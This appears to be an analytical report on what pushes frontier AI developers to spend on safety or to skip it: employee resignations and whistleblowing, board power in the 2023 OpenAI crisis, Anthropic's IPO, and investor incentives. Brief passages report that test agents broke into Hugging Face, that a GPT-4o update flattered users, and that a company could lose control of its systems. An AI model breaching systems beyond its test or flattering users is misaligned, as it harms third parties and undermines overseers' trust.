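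The limit also has to affect the developer's actual plans. Suppose a company expects its next model to reach 0.74 on OpenAI's scale. A promise to stop at 0.70 would force it to hold the model back, while a promise to stop at 0.75 would change nothing for now. Outsiders would need to see the company's plans to know whether a limit affects them, and embedded evaluators could see those plans. A developer that meant to cheat would resist giving evaluators access to its unreleased models, because that access would cost it the extra $13 billion.

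Competition law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown, because American companies that agree to restrict what they produce may be breaking it. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. But the US Justice Department lets companies ask in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Submitting a draft with a numerical limit, a starting date and a way to check compliance would take little effort, and a developer that kept calling for a joint slowdown without ever submitting one would be hard to believe.

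Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has published a scale that could be used to set a limit. Neither company has yet named a level at which it would stop if the other also stopped.

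## Employees as pressure on safety spending

The employees who signed the July petition asked the US government to act. They can also put pressure on their own companies, because few people know how to train a frontier model and a developer that loses them falls behind.

### How staff can make neglect expensive

Suppose a developer could save four weeks by skipping a safety test, and each week is worth $100 million to it. Skipping the test would then gain it $400 million, but each researcher who resigned in response would cost it $30 million in delayed work and recruitment. The developer would skip the test if ten researchers would resign, at a cost of $300 million, but run it if 15 would, at a cost of $450 million.

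Higher stakes don't necessarily weaken this pressure. If each week becomes worth $200 million, a researcher's work probably becomes more valuable too. If the cost of losing one researcher doubles to $60 million, 15 resignations are still enough. But if AI can do half of that researcher's work, the cost falls back to $30 million, and the developer would skip the test unless at least 27 people would resign over it.

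Employees can put strong pressure on a developer by threatening to resign. OpenAI's staff showed this in 2023, when most of them threatened to leave over Sam Altman's dismissal, though they wanted their chief executive back, not more spending on safety.

Employees can also refuse particular work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to design AI for weapons. Google gave up little because the contract was tiny by its standards, and in 2025 it dropped the promise.

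Advising leaders is much less risky for employees, and they can do it early because they see a model before the public does. But leaders may ignore the advice, as OpenAI did when some testers felt something was off about its flattering GPT-4o update. The advice can also be wrong. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the cybersecurity tests did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in those tests broke into Hugging Face.

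### Shares, secrecy and replaceable staff

Frontier developers pay their staff partly in shares, which employees receive only after staying for a set time. According to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first shares were due. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so a slowdown across the industry could cost him money. Other researchers who resigned over safety had presumably waited for their shares.

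As AGI gets closer, unvested shares may become more valuable, which gives employees more to lose by resigning or arguing for a slowdown. Shares they have already sold have the opposite effect, since someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to quit.

Employees can also lose their jobs for sharing what they know. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who allegedly gave confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information but did not say what it was or who had received it, so it is unclear whether the three were trying to warn anyone. A company needs strict confidentiality rules to protect its models from theft, but those rules also make it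 riskier for staff to ask outsiders for a second opinion.

Whistleblower law lowers that risk only for some kinds of speech. California's AI law protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. This protection doesn't cover employees who take documents to a journalist or an independent research group.

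The people most worried about AI may never join a frontier developer, or may leave early, so those who remain tend to be more comfortable with the work. Coxon told Time magazine that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their part of it as safe as possible. Worried employees don't always want to slow down. Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead, which resembles the saviour's trap in Tan's model.

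Finally, AI is taking over some of the work that made staff hard to replace. Coxon told a Stanford audience in November that students with technical skills had about a year left to contribute at the frontier labs, as Grayson (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*. If he is right, employees will have the least influence when the stakes are highest. However, Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June, and the company still needed people to choose projects and check the results, each of whom may be harder to replace than an ordinary programmer was. But a company that depends on fewer people has fewer to keep happy and can choose them for their loyalty.

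### What changed after employees spoke out

| Episode | What changed soon afterwards | Did employees cause the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from OpenAI and the "right to warn" letter, April to June 2024 | OpenAI released former staff from promises not to criticise it, but dissolved its Superalignment team | Very probably, in the case of the promises |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators | Unclear, since Amodei gave other reasons |
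| David Robinson leaves OpenAI, October 2026 | No known change in resources, rules or schedules that resulted | No evidence of an effect |
| Report of staff doubts about unreleased models, November 2026 | Anthropic announced its pretraining delay and moved more staff to alignment | The report didn't cause the delay, but the doubts may have contributed |

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. In May the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing employees had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI soon told former staff that it would not enforce the terms.

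On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to allow criticism about risks, to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after those channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it mainly covers illegal conduct, and many of the dangers of AI come from conduct that is legal. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

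These events made it less risky to criticise OpenAI, but they don't seem to have made the company spend more on safety. The Superalignment team never got the computing power it was promised, and in 2025 some testers had less than a week to test o3. OpenAI didn't have to give up computing power or time to drop the exit terms.

Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, reached far more people when he resigned. His post on X had more than 115 million views within about a day. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate for the pressure they were under. He also believed that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared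 that racing would force it to cut corners. His resignation is therefore more a prediction about a high-stakes period than evidence of past carelessness.

Amodei's essay proposing a slowdown came out four days after the resignation, which is very little time to plan a new policy. Amodei attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face breach. Coxon argued at Stanford that the labs paid "lip service" to slowing down so that their employees would not leave in large numbers. If he is right, staff already influence what their leaders say. Three weeks after that talk, Anthropic announced its six-week delay, which is harder to dismiss as lip service. Anthropic may have acted partly to keep worried employees, but no public evidence shows this.

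David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. He said the company's trial-and-error approach to finding problems guarantees periodic failures, and warned that these failures were growing as the systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He wanted layers of safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power.

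OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices. Five days before the essay, it had proposed safety cases modelled on those two industries. Robinson and OpenAI therefore had similar ideals, but he doubted that OpenAI's culture would allow it to live up to them. OpenAI had resumed frontier training two days before the essay and did not announce another pause in response.

### Doubts about models that nobody outside has seen

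*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety or no longer understood how serious the danger was.

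The article draws on more than two dozen sources, a large number for such a secretive industry. But the two companies employ thousands of people, and the most alarmed are probably the most willing to speak to a reporter. The article is therefore good evidence that the dispute exists, but weak evidence of how many employees are on each side.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had already delayed pretraining to allow more security work. It said this six days before Amodei announced the delay, so the article can't have caused the decision, though the doubts employees had been raising inside the company could have.

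Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A developer that did this would give up substantial sales, but that wouldn't necessarily buy safety. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, as the Hugging Face breach had already shown. The developer could also use the model to build its successor faster.

If companies kept their models internal, employees' warnings would matter more, since hardly anyone else would know what the models could do. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, warns in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. He doubts that governments will be willing to restrain AI while only the companies can see the most advanced systems, and he wants outside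 assessments and stricter reporting of near misses.

### Whether worried employees should leave

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told frontier developers' employees to leave if they prioritised safety (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). He argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company must win because its rivals would be worse, and warns that people who love their work find reasons to continue it, as he did for years.

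Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders do. His non-profit, LawZero, offers them another place to work. It is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in recruiting the people he is addressing, though he would presumably give similar advice without that interest.

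Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shares much of this fear and has stayed. In reply to Coxon, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The argument for staying in his position is that a developer determined to continue will be safer if it has good alignment researchers. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 technical employees to alignment would have achieved less if the experienced people who could guide them had already left. Hubinger's reply also shows that at least one senior employee could give a stark public warning without resigning first.

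The effect of a departure probably depends on the employee's job. Losing a pretraining researcher like Coxon slows the company somewhat, but after losing a safety researcher it may advance just as fast while being less able to notice danger. Safety researchers who move to an outside evaluator, as Benton did, can still use their knowledge if developers give the evaluator enough access.

### How justified departures can make a company less careful

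Benton says his former colleagues face a dilemma. If they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

For example, suppose a developer has 100 engineers and needs at least 71 of them to release a model. If 40 would refuse to work on an unsafe release, only 60 are willing, so the developer has to delay. If 20 of those 40 resign, the developer still has only 60 willing engineers, and the delay continues. But if it then hires 20 replacements, of whom only two would refuse, it has 78 willing engineers and can go ahead.

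Each of the 20 who resigned could correctly say that staying would have changed nothing, because with the other 19 replaced, at least 77 engineers would still have been willing. But if all 20 had stayed, the developer could not have released the model. Resigning would still have been right if the 20 used the time before their replacements arrived to persuade a regulator to step in. That time would shrink if AI agents could fill the vacancies immediately.

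OpenAI's history after 2024 fits this pattern, since it lost about half of its AGI safety staff and later gave some testers less time. But the tests could have been shorter because automated testing got faster. Some of the staff who left also strengthened Anthropic's safety work.

Employees who want to keep their influence could agree in advance on what would make them leave together. For example, 30 engineers could publicly promise to resign if the developer released a model without a particular safeguard. They would keep their influence while they stayed, and the developer would know before deciding what it stood to lose. But each engineer would have to trust the others to resign and give up their shares.

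## Investors and boards as pressure on safety spending

A company's directors can block a release with a single board vote, whereas engineers can do so only if enough of them act together. Directors can also dismiss a chief executive who wants to wait. Because directors usually answer to the owners, their decisions can be influenced by whether owners gain more from speed or from care.

### What owners gain and lose

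Investors want a return, and most of a frontier developer's value lies in future growth. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its success depends largely on having the best frontier AI. It adds that capabilities may then advance faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

Owners also have reasons to want developers to be careful. Victims can sue, customers can leave, and a large enough disaster would make the shares worthless. Directors of Delaware companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, must try to monitor the risks most central to the business, and shareholders can sue them if they don't. This duty doesn't require directors to slow development.

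Limited liability weakens shareholders' reasons to pay for safety. They can lose what they invested, but they don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could gain $5 billion by skipping some safety work, but doing so would raise the chance of an accident that causes $1 trillion of damage by one percentage point. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the shareholders can lose only the $100 billion company, so their expected loss is $1 billion, which is less than the $5 billion gain.

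If the company grows to $1 trillion, the shareholders' expected loss rises to $10 billion, and they want the safety work done unless speed has also become ten times as valuable.

Insurance could make owners care about damage to others, because an insurer would charge a careless company more. This probably won't work for the largest disasters. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the company for writing far less about the risks to everyone else, though securities law only requires companies to warn the people who buy their shares.

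### Investors who own several rivals

An investor who owns shares in competing developers should want them to race less, because one developer's gain is partly another's loss. In the two-lab example with a 20% chance of catastrophe, the labs together expect $40 billion if both race, $70 billion if one slows and $100 billion if both slow. Someone who owned 10% of each lab would want both to slow, and would gain even if only one did.

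*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon 14.6% after the company's share offering. Microsoft, OpenAI's main early backer, also bought Anthropic shares.

Suppose the two labs were Google's and Anthropic's. If only Google's lab slowed down, it would lose $3 billion and Anthropic would gain $33 billion. Google's stake in Anthropic would give it $4.4 billion of that gain, so Google would come out ahead. But if the chance of catastrophe were only 10%, Google's lab would lose $11.5 billion by slowing down, and Google's share of Anthropic's gain would be $3.6 billion, so it would race. A stake in a rival therefore encourages restraint mainly when the danger is high.

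Common owners also need a way to influence the companies. Google can slow its own lab, but its shares in Anthropic carry no vote on general matters. Funds that own a little of every large company can vote at most of them, but founders control the votes at several AI developers. Some economists argue that common ownership by large funds has raised American air fares, which would show that common ownership can reduce competition even when owners give no direct orders, but others dispute the evidence.

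Some common owners profit from the race. Seven companies bought Anthropic shares privately alongside the public offering, and five of them already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic. Broadcom, for example, supplies equipment, offers financing to help Anthropic pay for it, and has bought about $1 billion of shares. A slowdown that made Broadcom's AI shares safer could also reduce its sales.

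Limited liability weakens the argument further, because common ownership makes an investor count the harm that one lab does to the other, but not the harm that both do to everyone else. In the version of the two-lab example where slowing costs each lab $10 billion in delayed sales, a joint slowdown benefits the labs, or an investor who owns both, only if the probability of catastrophe is above about 7%. If the labs also had to pay for $10 trillion of damage to other people, that threshold would fall to about 0.2%.

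Investors with broad portfolios are a partial exception, because limited liability doesn't protect them from a fall in their other shares. An investor with $1 billion in AI companies and $9 billion in other companies would lose $2.8 billion, not $1 billion, in a disaster that wiped out the AI companies and cut other share prices by 20%.

### The OpenAI board crisis

The main test of a board's power came at OpenAI in November 2023, and *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes it in detail. The directors of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, chose their own successors and had to pursue safe AGI for the benefit of humanity. Microsoft owned 49% of the business and had committed up to $13 billion, but could not overrule them. OpenAI had advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

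On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Greg Brockman, the chair, resigned in protest.

The board's reasons for firing Altman are still disputed. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed he was launching products too hastily and telling them too little. The board learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with one director, Helen Toner, over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But a law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. The new board had an interest in that conclusion. The two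 explanations also overlap, because directors need to be able to trust a chief executive's reports to judge whether products are safe.

Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes beforehand. It publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI while privately pressing for his return. Other investors, led by Thrive Capital, also pressed for his return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission".

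The board held out for two more days and on 19 November appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to join them, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Altman soon returned as chief executive, and all but one of the original directors eventually left the board.

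OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. Microsoft had no vote, but it could offer the staff jobs and the computing power to continue their work, which gave it more influence than a vote would have. If most of a developer's value lies in employees who can leave together, its board can't safely defy both them and a rich partner.

The crisis is weaker evidence on whether a board could make a company pay for safety. The directors did not order a longer test, a delay or a bigger safety budget. Staff and investors would have found a two-month delay to one model much easier to accept than the dismissal of a popular leader. The directors also explained so little that employees who worried about safety had no specific danger to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. Microsoft had billions of dollars to protect whatever the board's reasons were,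 so its response does not show that it opposed safety measures.

Fried and Reiter use the term "guardians" for directors who can override investors for the sake of a mission. They argue that guardians can defeat their own purpose by going too far, as well as by giving in to investors, which is the failure critics usually expect. One of their examples is OpenAI, where directors and researchers who had pressed for safety lost influence or left. The other is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to stop sales in Israel in 2021. Its parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the Israeli licensee the right to sell there forever.

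The two cases are a small sample, and nobody knows how careful OpenAI would have become if the board had done nothing. But later directors know what happened to their predecessors, which probably makes them less willing to challenge a chief executive. Fried and Reiter also expect guardians at one or two developers to bring little benefit, because unrestrained competitors would take the opportunities those developers gave up.

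### Who can order a delay now

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. The committee can therefore stop a single release, which is a much narrower intervention than dismissing the chief executive.

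The veto may still be hard to use. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports Fried's view that Altman chose the current board, and that nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on that board. Fried doesn't expect the directors to do anything drastic soon. A committee that disagreed with the chief executive would also face pressure from the same staff and investors as the board did in 2023.

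Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and a physicist, with one place empty. Mowshowitz thinks this group looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

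The seven founders control the other three board seats. They jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the general vote but no right to profits. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The trust's majority can be weaker than it looks. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October 2026, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and Amodei could break a tie. Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of shareholders remove the trust. Fried argues that this makes the trustees careful not to go too far, but it also makes them less able to impose a costly delay. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the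 founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If so, they threaten the trustees' power more than outside investors do.

The other three frontier developers have no comparable guardians. Mark Zuckerberg has super-voting shares at Meta (The Next Web, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*). xAI merged with Elon Musk's SpaceX in February 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes.

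| Developer | Who can order a delay | Who might resist it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive, board or the foundation's safety committee | Staff and investors, as in 2023 |
| Anthropic | Chief executive or board | Founders and employees, who may be able to remove the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management, subject to its founders | Other shareholders, who lack the votes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Other shareholders, who lack the votes |
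| xAI | Musk | Other shareholders, who lack the votes |

Founder control protects a leader from shareholder pressure, whether that leader wants to slow down or race. Amodei could delay pretraining soon after Anthropic's stock market debut without fear of losing a vote. Zuckerberg and Musk could do the same, so they could not credibly blame investors if they didn't.

Public benefit status does little to ease the pressure on safety spending. It lets directors sacrifice profit for safety but doesn't specify how much. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for striking the wrong balance, so people who might be harmed by a dangerous model can't sue on those grounds to stop it.

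### Anthropic as a public company

Anthropic's public offering was the largest ever, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The offering, a private sale and extra shares for the underwriters raised nearly $120 billion in total, of which Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion.

The money makes a short delay easier to afford. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year from 30 September, and the company could pay them from the new cash even if it earned nothing. A long delay is harder to afford because its commitments total roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and Anthropic warns that missing certain payments could cause defaults on others.

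A company with $100 billion in yearly revenue and $70 billion in fixed payments has $30 billion left for everything else. If a long delay lowers its revenue by 20%, it has only $10 billion left. Developers that order more chips in the hope of a bigger payoff add to their fixed payments, which makes stopping more financially painful.

Some of Anthropic's financing rewards speed more directly. The chipmaker AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. It paid half at the share sale, and the rest depends on further milestones. The sum is small for Anthropic, and Zinner notes that these contracts don't show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure the company.

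Anthropic devoted more than 90 pages of its prospectus to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already bypassed them, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic also told investors that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct, and that ordinary shareholders would generally be unable to change the result of any vote.

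These warnings are weak evidence of willingness to pay for safety. A company discloses risks partly so that shareholders can't later sue it for hiding them, and a warning doesn't commit it to act. But like an advance promise, the warnings may make a delay easier to defend to investors, although the prospectus referred to an industry-wide slowdown, not one by Anthropic alone.

Shareholder proposals are unlikely to force a change in either direction. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the founders' 50.1% also applies to such proposals. A proposal to extend or end the delay would fail even if every other vote supported it. In 2024, shareholders of Alphabet and Meta proposed reports on the risks of AI misinformation. Both proposals failed, and neither would have required a delay.

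### What investors reward and punish

Investors without votes can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that public benefit status could lead some investors to value Anthropic less highly. The debut showed little sign of this. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they closed at just over $97 on their first day, although American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They closed at $88.91 the next day and soon fell below the offer price, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune.

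The 30 November announcement of the pretraining delay is the clearest test of how investors respond to a sacrifice for safety. Shares in the company, worth around $1.5 trillion, then rose 7%, adding more than $100 billion to its value. That is far more than any likely effect of the delay on revenue, so investors must have been responding mostly to something else. They may have thought the delay made a disaster or harsh regulation less likely, or inferred that the next model would be very powerful. The wider market may also have moved the price. The rise is some evidence that investors tolerate a six-week delay, but they might react very differently to a year-long one.

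Investors haven't clearly punished weaker safety commitments. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, while the company's valuation kept rising. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion and withdrew its general promise to pause alone. By November its valuation had roughly quadrupled.

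That doesn't mean investors rewarded the change. In the same month, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic's valuation quadrupled after that refusal too. When revenue grows this fast, it is hard to tell from a company's valuation what investors think of safety.

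Investors may have more influence when a company still needs their money. OpenAI has postponed its stock market debut, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve its 2025 structure. Fried told Gioino that if this structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. Such a change could let investors weaken the safety committee's veto without voting against it.
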